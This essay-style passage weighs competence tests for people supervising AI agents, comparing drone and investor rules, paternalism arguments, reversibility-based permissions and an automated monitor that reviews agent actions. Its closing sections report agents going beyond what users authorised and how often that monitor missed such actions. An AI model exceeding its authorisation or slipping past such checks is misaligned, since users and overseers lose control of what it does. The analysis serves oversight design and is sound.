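Article 4 sets a separate duty on "AI literacy", which applies to all AI systems. Cabral (2025) warns against confusing it with the oversight rule, which is about choosing someone fit for a particular role. The literacy duty is about giving staff a reasonable general understanding of the AI they use, so a firm could meet it by sending everyone on a course and still put the wrong person in charge of its recruitment agent.

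The Omnibus weakened the literacy duty. Organisations originally had to do their best to ensure a "sufficient" level of literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures that support its development, but the amended article explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level in any individual. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the law requires neither standardised training nor a certificate.

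The change matters less than the new wording suggests for anyone who wants to know whether staff are competent. In 2025, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* had already told companies that they did not have to measure what their employees knew. The Austrian regulator, RTR, noted before the amendment that the Act itself sets no fine for breaching the literacy duty. Employers still have a reason to take the duty seriously, because the Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of literacy can count as a failure of care, particularly if someone comes to harm.

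The Act largely exempts people who use agents in their private lives from these duties. For example, it doesn't require someone whose agent sorts their personal email to know anything about that agent. The duties fall on "deployers", and the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A separate clause exempts such people from deployers' obligations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Omnibus changed neither passage.

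Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) suggests what records employers could keep. For staff in general, a record of awareness training would be enough. For people whose job requires them to use an AI system, the employer would record training on that system and explain in writing why it suits their role. The employer would assess and document the competence of anyone who operates or oversees a high-risk system. Those people would have to be able to recognise malfunctions, detect bias, and know when and how to intervene. The employer would review the assessment at least once a year, and whenever the system changed.

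This proposal is more promising than a general licence because it ties the evidence to one system and gives it an expiry date. But Interface lists skills without providing a test for them. It advises against a certificate for now, arguing that one introduced before there is a validated measure of AI literacy could become a box-ticking exercise. It cites a 2024 review that found the available questionnaires were made for students and the general public, and that researchers had tested few of them beyond basic validity. The proposal also has the same gap as the law. An accountant whose agent pays invoices would normally need only a training record, so the employer might never find out whether the training had worked.

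### Drone tests

Drones are a useful precedent because anyone can buy one, and regulators have to deal with hobbyists as well as professionals. In the EU, the requirements grow with the risk, as EASA's *Who issues the remote pilot competency certificate for the 'open' category* explains. Pilots of the lightest drones, under 250 grams, have to read the manual at most. Most others have to complete an online course and exam. To fly a heavier drone, of up to four kilograms, within 150 metres of uninvolved people, pilots have to pass a further supervised exam. Even then, they normally have to stay at least 30 metres away.

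The table compares four basic tests. The EU exam is the Finnish version, from Traficom's *Online theoretical knowledge examination in subcategories A1 and A3*. *What is the drone Flyer ID test?*, a guide by the drone dealer heliguy, is the source for the UK test. The US has one test for recreational pilots, which the FAA's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)* describes, and another, known as Part 107, for everyone else.

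| Test | To pass | After a failure | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU online exam | 75% of 40 questions, with at least half right in each subject | Unlimited attempts within a month | Five years |
| UK Flyer ID | 30 of 40 questions, with the rules open beside the test | Free retakes | Five years |
| US recreational test | All questions, after correcting any mistakes | The pilot corrects the answers or starts again | For life |
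| US Part 107 | 70% of 60 questions | A 14-day wait | Indefinite, with an online course every two years |

These tests mainly measure what pilots know about rules and safety. Pilots who want to fly heavier drones near people in the EU also have to practise flying, but they do this on their own and then declare that they have done so. The regulator therefore takes the pilot's word for the skill that matters most in flight. Most Part 107 applicants don't take a flying test either, and according to the FAA's *Section 5. UAS Pilot Testing, Certification and Responsibilities*, they don't need an instructor to vouch for them.

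A test can be useful even if almost everyone passes it. An older article, ISHN's *Drone pilot test stresses safety*, reports that 92% of people pass the Part 107 exam. The exam may be easy, or people may prepare for it. One photographer quoted in Gizmodo's *Basically No One Is Getting Fined for Flying Drones* had studied for weeks. The US recreational test ensures that pilots have seen the right answers, but it isn't meant to separate good pilots from bad ones, since everyone who finishes it ends up with full marks. A similar test for agent users could teach them in ten minutes that an agent may lose an instruction during a long session. Yue would have learned what she needed to know from it, but her certificate would not have been evidence that she could supervise the agent.

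There is little data on what drone pilots know after the test. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Drone Awareness Tracker* (2024) surveyed 500 drone users. When asked how high they could legally fly, only 20% named the 400-foot limit without prompting, and 27% picked it from a list. Yet 67% were confident that they could follow the rules. Some of those who got the limit wrong may have named a lower one and would have flown safely. The survey can't show how much the test teaches, because it included people who had never taken it, and only 49% of respondents had registered as operators. It does show that many drone users were confident they could follow the rules even though they didn't know the height limit.

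People also let their qualifications lapse. *UK Drone Flyer ID Renewals Collapse*, a press release from the drone services company HireDronePilot, reports official figures that the company obtained through a freedom-of-information request. In 2024, 100,739 Flyer IDs expired and pilots renewed only 6,954. Many of the people who didn't renew may have lost interest in drones after five years. The figures don't distinguish them from people who fly illegally, so they don't establish the compliance crisis that the company describes.

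It is harder still to establish whether any of these tests has made flying safer. Before the recreational test existed, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no plans to work out what data it would need to judge whether its oversight of drones was effective. The UK's test has applied to drones above 100 grams since 1 January 2026, according to the CAA's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules*. The threshold was previously 250 grams.

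### Investors who vouch for themselves

Retail finance has tried self-certification as well as tests. In the UK, companies promoting shares in unlisted businesses can apply fewer safeguards to people who sign a statement that they are "sophisticated" investors. Signatories don't have to pass a test of their understanding, but they do have to meet one of several criteria, such as having made more than one investment in an unlisted company in the past two years, or having recently been a director of a company with a turnover of at least £1 million.

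The seller wants the signature as much as the buyer does, and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, has warned of firms that coach or pressure ordinary savers into signing. The government tightened the criteria in January 2024, raising the turnover figure to £1.6 million and no longer accepting past investments as proof, but it restored the old criteria that March after protests from start-ups and their investors. An agent's maker would be in the seller's position if it let the agent act with more autonomy for anyone who ticked a box marked "expert".

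EU rules require investment firms to test some customers, but the customers usually don't have to pass. Before selling a complex product without giving advice, a firm has to ask about the customer's knowledge and experience. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm has to warn the customer, who can generally still buy it. Such tests applied to contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements, yet in 2018 the EU's markets regulator reported that 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money on them. The customers who passed or ignored the warning were clearly not, as a group, good at trading these contracts. They might have lost more without the tests, though, and someone can understand a bet perfectly and still lose it.

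A warning that users can dismiss would probably work even less well for agents. Users of Claude Code already approve nearly all permission prompts, and they would probably also dismiss a warning such as "You may not be qualified to supervise this task."

### What a pass would tell an employer

Suppose 100 people apply for a licence to supervise a bookkeeping agent, and 30 of them are competent. Suppose also that the licensing test passes 80% of the competent applicants and fails 80% of the incompetent ones.

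| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Not competent | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Of the 38 who pass, 24 are competent, or 63%. An employer who hires one of them at random has more than a one in three chance of getting someone who can't do the job. The test is wrong about only one applicant in five, but there are so many more incompetent applicants than competent ones that the ones who pass by mistake make up a large share of those who pass. If 70 of the 100 applicants had been competent, the same test would have passed 62 people, 56 of them competent, or 90%.

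The figures look better from the public's point of view, because the licence reduces the number of incompetent people supervising the agent from 70 to 14. But six competent people are refused a licence, and some of them may depend on the work. The 14 incompetent people who get one also now have official support for their mistaken belief that they are competent.

If the licences went instead to the 38 applicants who rated their own ability highest, only about 15 of them (40%) would be competent, compared with 63% of those licensed by the test. This assumes that self-ratings follow ability as weakly as they usually do (a correlation of .29).

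The test keeps this advantage only if it measures supervision. A short exam can accurately measure the subject it covers. If scores correlate with ability at .77, the earlier estimate for a 20-question grammar test, about 78% of people would land on the correct side of the median. But if a licence exam covers liability and safety rules, its scores may have much less to do with catching an agent's errors. If it classified only 60% of applicants correctly, 46 people would pass and 18 of them (39%) would be competent, so the exam would be no more useful to an employer than the applicants' own opinions.

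Retakes also weaken a licence as evidence of competence. The next table shows their effect on the earlier test that is right 80% of the time, assuming that everyone who fails tries again and that luck on one attempt doesn't affect the next.

| Attempts allowed | People who pass | Competent people among them | Competent people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 24 (63%) | 6 |
| 2 | 54 | 29 (53%) | 1 |
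| 3 | 64 | 30 (47%) | 0 |
| 6 | 82 | 30 (37%) | 0 |

RealistSec proposes a limit of six attempts, with a 24-hour wait after two failures. It took both rules from its description of the UK's test for buyers of crypto assets. Repeated attempts would be less independent than the table assumes, because someone who fails for lack of knowledge will tend to fail again. Some applicants would learn between attempts, which is the best argument for allowing retakes, but others would only remember the questions. An examiner could keep most of the benefit of retakes by requiring a course between attempts and writing new questions.

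### Different jobs, newer models and help from AI

A driving licence is useful for many cars because they have similar controls and fail in similar ways. Agents vary much more in the jobs they do. Someone who can spot a wrong payment may be unable to read the code that the same agent writes. The driver's licence proposal would still have a single class, to keep it simple and quick to adopt. Drone regulators divide pilots by the drone's weight and its distance from people, which they can measure. Licence classes for supervising agents would have to be based on the kind of work, such as bookkeeping or database administration, and would need examiners who knew that work.

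Agents also change faster than drones. A five-year licence issued in late 2021 would have covered its holder from a year before ChatGPT appeared until now, and the holder's skill may also fade in that time. RealistSec would test general principles instead of particular products so that the exam stayed relevant. That would make the licence last longer, but it would leave out much of what a supervisor needs to know about how a particular agent tends to fail on a particular job. Interface's rule of reviewing an assessment whenever the system changes suits agents better, but it could mean almost constant testing for a company whose supplier updates its model every few months, unless the review covered only what had changed.

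Chatbots have made cheating easier. They can answer multiple-choice questions about safety rules, and there is no good way to detect this in an online exam without an invigilator. RealistSec uses identity checks to stop people from making new accounts after they fail, but those checks don't establish who or what answered the questions. Some people skip the exam. EASA warns of websites that sell fake drone certificates. The organisations that run the US recreational drone test keep no record of the certificates they issue, so a police officer can't ask them whether one is real.

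A supervised practical exam would deal with several of these problems. Candidates would have to find and correct errors planted in an agent's finished work in their own field. An examiner could test a candidate on 50 errors in a day or two, enough to tell weak reviewers from strong ones, whereas planted permission prompts might take months to do this. Such an exam would cost far more than a web page with 40 questions. It would also show only what people can do when they know they are being tested, so the software would have to measure them continuously to find out whether they still pay attention during ordinary work.

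Examiners would also have to decide whether candidates may use AI. A ban would make cheating easier to define, but many supervisors will use a second AI system to check the agent's work, and an exam without one would test them under conditions they never work in. If candidates may use a second system, the result describes the person and the system together. A candidate who passed because that system found most of the errors would need to retake the exam after switching to a different one.

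## Is it paternalistic to restrict agents to users who pass a test?

People might object to having to pass an exam even if it accurately measured their ability to supervise an agent. Someone who wants to give an agent free access to their own files can argue that they have the right to risk losing them. The strength of that argument depends on who else could be harmed and how well the person understands the risk.

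### What makes a rule paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* that one party acts paternalistically towards another if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because it believes this will make them better off or promote their interests or values. He prefers a morally neutral definition, so calling a rule paternalistic leaves open whether it is wrong.

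A competence gate need not meet all three conditions for paternalism. Users who switch on a gate for themselves have consented to it. A company that adds one because it fears lawsuits isn't acting for the user's good. The condition about liberty is the hardest to apply. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is doubtful that the father has interfered with anyone's liberty. A company that withholds a function from its own product is in a similar position, at least while users can switch to another product.

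If a law required every maker to test its users, people could not avoid the test by switching makers. The law would be paternalistic if its purpose was to protect users from themselves, even though it applied only to makers. Dworkin calls such rules "impure" paternalism. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who have accepted the risk.

The classic objection to such laws comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Philosophers call this the harm principle.

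Mill discusses an apparent exception, in which a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him. Anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible but not certain, Mill would warn the man and let him decide, since nobody else can judge what the crossing is worth to him. He makes an exception for children, delirious people and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

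An agent's mistakes are nearly always a danger rather than a certainty, and there is usually time to warn the user because software can pause before it acts. The closest match to the bridge is a command that is sure to destroy something the user believes is safe, such as a setup script that would erase their photographs. A user answering the fiftieth prompt on a busy afternoon may also be too absorbed to think properly. That would justify stopping them for a moment, but it would hardly justify barring them from using the agent until they pass a test.

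Mill's remarks on poisons and professions support the same conclusion. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he accepts compulsory warning labels on poisons, because no buyer can want to be unaware that a product is poisonous. He rejects requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, which would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. Mill also wanted the state to offer voluntary exams and give a certificate to everyone who passed, but he thought it too dangerous to let governments exclude people from a profession for lacking one.

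### Who bears the harm

Imagine three people who supervise agents equally badly and have all turned off permission prompts.

The first is an amateur photographer whose agent tidies her hard disk and deletes pictures that matter only to her. A test requirement that kept her from turning off the prompts would protect nobody else. If a government imposed it to protect her, it would be paternalistic, and Mill's principle would rule it out.

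The second user runs a shop, and his agent writes to 5,000 strangers, demanding payment from some who owe nothing. They never agreed to the risk and had no say in his settings. Requiring him to pass a test in order to protect them would not be paternalistic. Mill adds, though, that a risk to others doesn't always justify interference. Supporters of the test would have to show how often and how badly agents harm strangers, whether poor supervision is the cause, and whether the test would prevent enough harm to justify the trouble it causes competent users. It matters little here whether the shopkeeper knows he is careless, because the strangers lose just as much either way.

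The third is a developer whose agent changes code that a whole team uses. Requiring her to pass a test would protect her colleagues, so it isn't paternalistic either. The team can also justify the requirement more simply, by agreeing that only people who have passed a test may let an agent change the code without review. Mill holds that people may regulate by mutual agreement whatever concerns only themselves, so the team doesn't have to prove its case as a legislature would. The agreement doesn't cover customers who run the finished software, who are in the same position as the shopkeeper's strangers.

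Many real cases put both the user and other people at risk. The photographer's disk may also hold a friend's wedding pictures, and a family may depend on the insurer's letter in one person's mailbox. Supporters of a paternalistic gate can therefore defend it by pointing to a third party. Mill warned that people can present almost any freedom as making some offence easier. One useful check is whether the supporters would still want the gate if the friend's pictures were on another disk.

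### Does a gate respect what the user really wants?

The photographer's case is the hardest for supporters of gates, but they have an answer based on Mill's bridge. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, says that people take a risk fully voluntarily when they know the relevant facts and nothing is forcing them or clouding their judgment. Most choices fall somewhat short of this. He defends soft paternalism, under which the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism, which he says has "an acrid moral flavor", also interferes with informed and voluntary choices.

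Feinberg illustrates the difference with a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. If the patient insists that the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact, and refusing him protects him from his ignorance. If he says the pleasure will be worth the damage, he has made a judgment about his own life. Feinberg would not let the state forbid him the drug in that case, unless the risk is so extreme that it casts doubt on his state of mind.

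A user who says "I'll notice if the agent deletes anything important" sounds like the patient who thinks the drug is harmless. The strongest argument for a gate in the photographer's case builds on this likeness:

1. People often misjudge how well they can supervise an agent.
2. Anyone who misjudges this also misjudges the risk of giving the agent more freedom.
3. People who accept a risk they have misjudged have not made an informed choice.
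4. Others may stop people from harming themselves through uninformed choices, because this respects what they really want.
5. Others may therefore withhold the freer mode until the user passes a test.

The first premise is true of people in general, but it doesn't show that the photographer is mistaken. By the earlier estimate, 59% of people who rate themselves above the median really are above it, so locking all of them out would override more correct judgments than wrong ones. Feinberg allows a presumption based on what most people would choose, but his example is a man about to chop off his own hand, and even he must have the chance to prove that he means it. Turning off permission prompts is far more ordinary. A supporter of gates can reply that people should take a test precisely because it measures the individual rather than people in general.

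The second and third premises hold only if the misjudgment is large enough to affect the decision. Suppose the photographer's agent saves her 50 hours a year and makes ten bad deletions. She expects to catch nine of them but catches only five.

| Trouble caused by each missed deletion | Yearly gain she expects | Yearly gain she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 hours | 45 hours |
| 20 hours | 30 hours | a loss of 50 hours |

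In the first row, she would make the same choice if she knew the truth, so her mistake is no reason to stop her. The second row is the only one in which she has chosen something she doesn't want. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg similarly came to hold that a choice need only be "voluntary enough", and that the standard rises with the size of the harm and how hard it is to reverse. The photographer would therefore need to understand very little if she had a good backup.

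The last step of the argument is the weakest, because soft paternalism lets others hold people back only until they understand the risk. A user who has taken the test and seen the result knows much more about the risk, whether they passed or failed. The argument therefore supports requiring people to take a test, but not to pass it.

In the earlier example of 100 applicants, 56 incompetent people and six competent ones failed the test. Suppose half of those 56 would still want the freer mode once they knew their results. Requiring a pass would then override the choices of 34 people, the 28 who accept the risk and the six who are competent, to protect the other 28. If everyone had to take the test but not pass it, those 28 could withdraw on their own.

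That assumes users believe their results, and in *Looks Fine to Me*, feedback barely changed people's confidence. A user who misses six out of ten planted errors and still expects to catch nearly all of them is like the patient who insists that the drug is harmless. But the doctor has good evidence about the drug, while ten planted errors are poor evidence about a user, so a user who distrusts a low score may be right. More examples would give better evidence, as would a trial run in which the agent works on a copy of the disk and the user looks for wrong deletions before seeing a full list. The photographer would then find out what she misses without losing any files.

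If she goes ahead, loses her pictures and wishes someone had stopped her, her choice may still have been informed. Arneson makes this point about young people who start smoking even though they know that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, we should judge their choice by how well they understood it when they made it.

Arneson thinks Feinberg goes too far in ruling out hard paternalism. An absolute ban would rule out even trivial interference that could spare someone an enormous loss. He contrasts a rule that drivers must wear seat belts with a theocracy that dictates every important choice. On his view, a government could perhaps require a short test before anyone lets an agent move their whole pension, even if some people who fail it fully understand the danger. The same reasoning gives much less support to requiring a test before someone lets an agent delete holiday photographs.

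### Correcting people's judgment without asking them

A product could also interfere with how users form their opinions while leaving them free to act. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defends this kind of interference in *Epistemic Paternalism*. He argues that people overestimate their own reasoning, so they tend not to see why they should take advice or use reasoning aids, even though they can see why others should. Offering help only to those who want it will therefore miss many who need it. He concludes that it is sometimes acceptable to interfere with people's inquiry without their consent to give them a more accurate view.

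Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, gives two examples of epistemic paternalism. A judge keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jury so that it won't prejudice them, and a health department makes doctors use statistical models because doctors overestimate their own skill at diagnosis. Similarly, an agent's software might hide its reassuring summary until users have recorded their own verdict on the work, or show users how often they miss errors whether or not they ask.

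The experiment by Ma and colleagues fits the argument from overconfidence. Its worst-calibrated participants were more satisfied with their confidence than some better-calibrated ones, so they would have had little reason to volunteer for training.

As Croce reports it, Ahlstrom-Vij also requires those who want to interfere to have evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives. The logic tutorial that He and colleagues tested would not meet this standard, because people who had underrated themselves did worse afterwards, though that may have been partly chance. Compulsory feedback might meet it, but someone would have to test the feedback on users who underrate themselves as well as on overconfident ones.

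Croce doubts that expertise alone entitles anyone to interfere, because knowing a subject differs from knowing what will help a particular person understand it. An agent's maker may know how the agent fails but have little idea how a bookkeeper reads the screen. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, thinks helpers usually do better by asking first. He imagines someone at a library who hides an unreliable book on the Vietnam War from a beginner. Asking her might have revealed that the book was a good introduction to the part of the war that interested her. Similarly, a user who is learning to program may want to find the agent's mistakes without help.

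Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that correcting one belief can distort others because pieces of evidence interact, and that few people know enough about another person's beliefs to prevent this. For example, software that hid an agent's statements of confidence to stop users from trusting them too much could also hide the only sign that a job was unusual.

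Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why it is valuable to improve someone's beliefs at all. If the reason is that it makes their life go better, the defence of epistemic paternalism becomes a defence of ordinary paternalism. That seems right for AI agents, since hardly anyone wants to be well calibrated about their mailbox except as a way to keep their mail.

Planting errors to test users raises a further problem because it deceives them for their own good. Dworkin thinks such lies are wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Asking users in advance to agree to unannounced tests would remove most of the objection, and they would still not know when a test was coming.

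### The case against gatekeepers

Whoever sets the test can also be overconfident and may measure the wrong skill, as Tesla did with its Safety Score. Even if the test measured skill perfectly, the agent's maker wouldn't know how much the photographer values her pictures or how much she needs the time the agent would save her. This was Mill's reason for letting people decide for themselves whether to take uncertain risks.

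The people who decide who qualifies also have interests of their own. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argues that licensing usually benefits the people who hold licences. Members of a trade care far more about its rules than any one customer does, so they lobby for licences, run the boards that issue them and keep competitors out. Customers pay more, and some go without the service. If people only need help recognising competent practitioners, Friedman thinks certificates are enough, because customers can still choose someone without one. He accepts that licences could in principle be justified by "neighborhood effects", meaning harm to outsiders, as when an incompetent doctor lets an epidemic spread, but he still opposes licensing doctors.

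Friedman's distinction roughly matches the three cases, since the strangers in the shopkeeper's case are outsiders and the photographer harms nobody else. His argument for certificates fits the photographer less well, because he was thinking of customers who need information about somebody else. She is judging herself, so a certificate helps only if she takes the exam and believes the result. His warning about incumbents applies more directly, because large AI companies could afford to test and identify every user more easily than small ones, and firms that sell courses would gain from a rule that made people take them.

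The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a kind of competence test for voters in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He starts with a jury that ignores the evidence or decides out of prejudice. Enforcing its verdict would be unjust, he argues, because people have a right that anyone who holds political power over them be competent and use that power competently. This is his competence principle. He concludes that universal suffrage violates this right and that only sufficiently competent citizens should vote. The principle isn't paternalistic, since its purpose is to protect the people who have to live with the decision.

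Brennan writes about political power, so his principle applies to software only by analogy. In one respect the case for a test is stronger for agents than for voting, because a single vote almost never decides an election, while a single user's approval can lead an agent to send 5,000 letters. Some of Brennan's critics, such as Hélène Landemore, argue that large and varied groups can decide well even if many of their members know little. Group judgment doesn't protect the shopkeeper's strangers, because he decides alone.

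Another objection to testing voters does apply to testing supervisors. David Estlund points out that the people who pass a test may differ from everyone else in ways that bias their decisions and that nobody can fully measure. He also denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. A supervisor test written by programmers could favour people who think like them and exclude an experienced bookkeeper who catches wrong payments but doesn't know the technical terms. Brennan concedes that people could reasonably object to any way of selecting voters, but considers universal suffrage more unjust. If having power over others requires competence, as he argues, the people who set a compulsory test also have to show that it works.

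Requiring a test can also prevent people from learning. Mill thought it better for people to do many things themselves, even when officials would do them better, because practice strengthens their judgment. Feinberg adds that adults who are treated as children will in time become like children. This argument is weaker for agents, since long use alone doesn't seem to make people better supervisors, perhaps because nobody shows them what they missed. Practice is a good reason to open a function to beginners if they get feedback and can undo their mistakes, but otherwise they may only become more confident.

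### Warn, delay, teach or block

Requiring users to pass a test is the most restrictive of several ways to protect them. The table lists four, from least to most restrictive.

| Measure | What happens when the photographer turns off the prompts | Choice she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | She reads that the agent may delete files for good, and how many errors she missed in her last trial | She can go ahead at once |
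| Delay | The agent waits an hour before it erases anything permanently | She can go ahead, but later |
| Teach | She has to complete a ten-minute lesson and test, whatever her score | She can go ahead after spending the time |
| Block | The prompts stay on until she passes | She can use the agent with prompts, or a different product |

The order isn't fixed, since a week's delay could burden her more than the lesson. Dworkin doesn't think a warning label interferes with liberty, so a warning isn't paternalistic by his definition. A soft paternalist can accept the delay and the lesson as mild interferences, as long as they are temporary and help her understand the risk.

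Evidence that people continue past a warning would not be enough to justify a delay, because some of them will have read the warning, understood it and disagreed. The agent's maker could ask a random sample of users, just after they continue, what the agent can now do and what they could lose. If most can't say, the warning has failed to inform them. The maker could then make a randomly chosen group wait, and check whether they understand the risk or change their minds more often than people who don't wait. A delay should mainly help people who were in a hurry.

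If people still accept bad commands when they have plenty of time, they probably lack knowledge, and a lesson makes more sense than a longer wait. To compare the two fairly, the maker could give one group a ten-minute lesson and another a ten-minute delay, then plant errors among the agent's proposals some weeks later. Without the delay group, the maker couldn't tell whether the lesson had taught people anything or had only slowed them down.

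Blocking the photographer would need much stronger evidence. The possible loss would have to be severe and permanent, and many users would have to remain mistaken about their own odds after the lesson. The test would have to identify those users reliably. The maker would also need to know what users blocked from the freer mode do next, because they may move to a product with fewer protections or borrow a colleague's account.

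When strangers bear the harm, what users understand matters much less than how much damage they do. The most useful comparison would be between the number of harmful errors per 1,000 jobs among users who passed the test and among those who failed, with both groups using the freer mode. To do this safely, an agent's maker could let a random sample of users who failed use that mode on jobs where a second person checks every message before it goes out. If the users who failed let through no more harmful errors than those who passed, the test would be excluding people without protecting anyone.

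## Can permissions depend on the action instead of the person?

An agent's maker could avoid testing anyone by setting the same limits for every user, based on how much harm an action could do and how easily the user could undo it. The photographer's agent could then tidy her disk but never permanently erase a file, and she would not have to judge or prove her competence to get this protection.

According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), whether an action can be undone depends on the tools and on how difficult or expensive it is to reverse, not on who approved it. For example, an expert's approval doesn't make a permanent deletion reversible. This is why permissions can depend on the action instead of the person.

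### Sorting the mailbox agent's actions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three levels of control. Routine actions that the user can reverse go ahead and appear in a log. Riskier ones trigger a notice, and the user has a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. Actions that are irreversible, costly or high-risk wait for approval. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) divides actions more finely and separates messages to outsiders from changes the user can reverse. A mailbox agent could follow rules like these:

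| Action | What could go wrong | Can the owner undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or summarise a message | The summary is misleading | There is nothing to undo | Runs freely |
| Label or file a message | The owner can't find it | Yes | Runs freely and appears in a log |
| Draft a reply | Nothing, until someone sends it | Yes | Runs freely, with a notice |
| Delete a message | The owner loses something important | Yes, while it is in the bin | The message goes to the bin |
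| Write to a stranger | The stranger reads something false or private | No | Waits for approval |
| Empty the bin | The messages are gone for good | No | Only the owner can do it |

The software has to enforce these rules, because an agent can lose an instruction that exists only in the conversation, as Summer Yue's did. Under the rules in the table, her agent could still have moved her emails to the bin, but she could have restored them all.

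A bin helps only if the owner notices the mistake in time. If it keeps messages for 30 days and the owner doesn't notice for ten months that the insurer's letter is missing, the letter can't be recovered. Keeping deleted messages for a year or more would solve this at little cost, and would help most owners more than a lesson in spotting bad deletions.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out a five-level scale of reversibility. An action that changes something counts as fully reversible only if the system has a complete record of the previous state, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it from the server. *Parallax* (2026) likewise recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world, since restoring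 a saved copy can't take back an email.

Restoring the old state can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, putting back a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased changes that someone else had made since. A user who clicks "undo" therefore needs to know what else has changed.

Someone has to sort the actions, which is harder than the mailbox example suggests. With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use, putting 62% in the safest class and 21% in the most dangerous. Sufi then rated a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the original list on only 75. Nearly all the other ratings were stricter, partly because people can disagree about whether a change is reversible if others may have seen it. The sample contained relatively few easy cases, so this result exaggerates the overall disagreement.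 But a user choosing limits alone would probably find the borderline cases at least as difficult.

Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't always reduce the number of prompts either. On records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, Waghmare and Sufi's system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, while a simpler rule that separated only reading from writing would have asked 1,895 times. A mailbox agent that mostly labels and bins messages would ask less often, but an agent that answers customers would ask constantly.

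### Reversible but wrong

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". But the user can undo an error only after someone finds it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants could reverse every edit to the program that ignored refunds, but they still let most silent defects through. A firm that used such a program might send customers wrong balances for months.

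Limits based on the action therefore protect people much better against destroyed files than against bad work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* partly accounts for this by adding four questions about each action: how severe the harm would be, whether a check independent of the AI exists, whether a hostile person could influence the action, and whether there is time for a competent person to review it. If there isn't time for that review, a competent person can't approve each action, so the only choices are to automate it fully or not at all.

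### Automated review by default

Fixed rules can't deal with every action, because the same command may be harmless in one project and disastrous in another. In "auto mode", a second AI model reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode has been the default on most Claude Code subscription plans since August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in auto mode on every plan, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

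Auto mode combines automated review with limits based on whether an action can be reversed. As Anthropic described it before it became the default, the agent can read files and make edits within the project, which the user can reverse, without review. A model reviews most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

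Anthropic tested auto mode on the dangerous commands it had planted among the permission prompts shown to 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, whereas the testers had refused about one in seven. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the total only to 943. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and an automated check should do well on those.

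Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least about as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

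These percentages can't show which mode is safer overall, because they leave out how often each mode's sessions were flagged. If the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about six manual sessions and about seven auto mode sessions per 10,000 would be seriously harmful. Auto mode is safer overall only if its sessions were flagged less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't report those rates.

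Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, either. People working on a live database may have kept manual approval because their work was dangerous. If so, their sessions would contain more serious harm whichever mode they used. The company also did the analysis itself and doesn't say how many sessions it graded. The figures make it plausible that automated review is safer than the way most people use approval prompts, but a randomised trial would be much better evidence.

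Anthropic's earlier results were worse. The automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that an early version of the check missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

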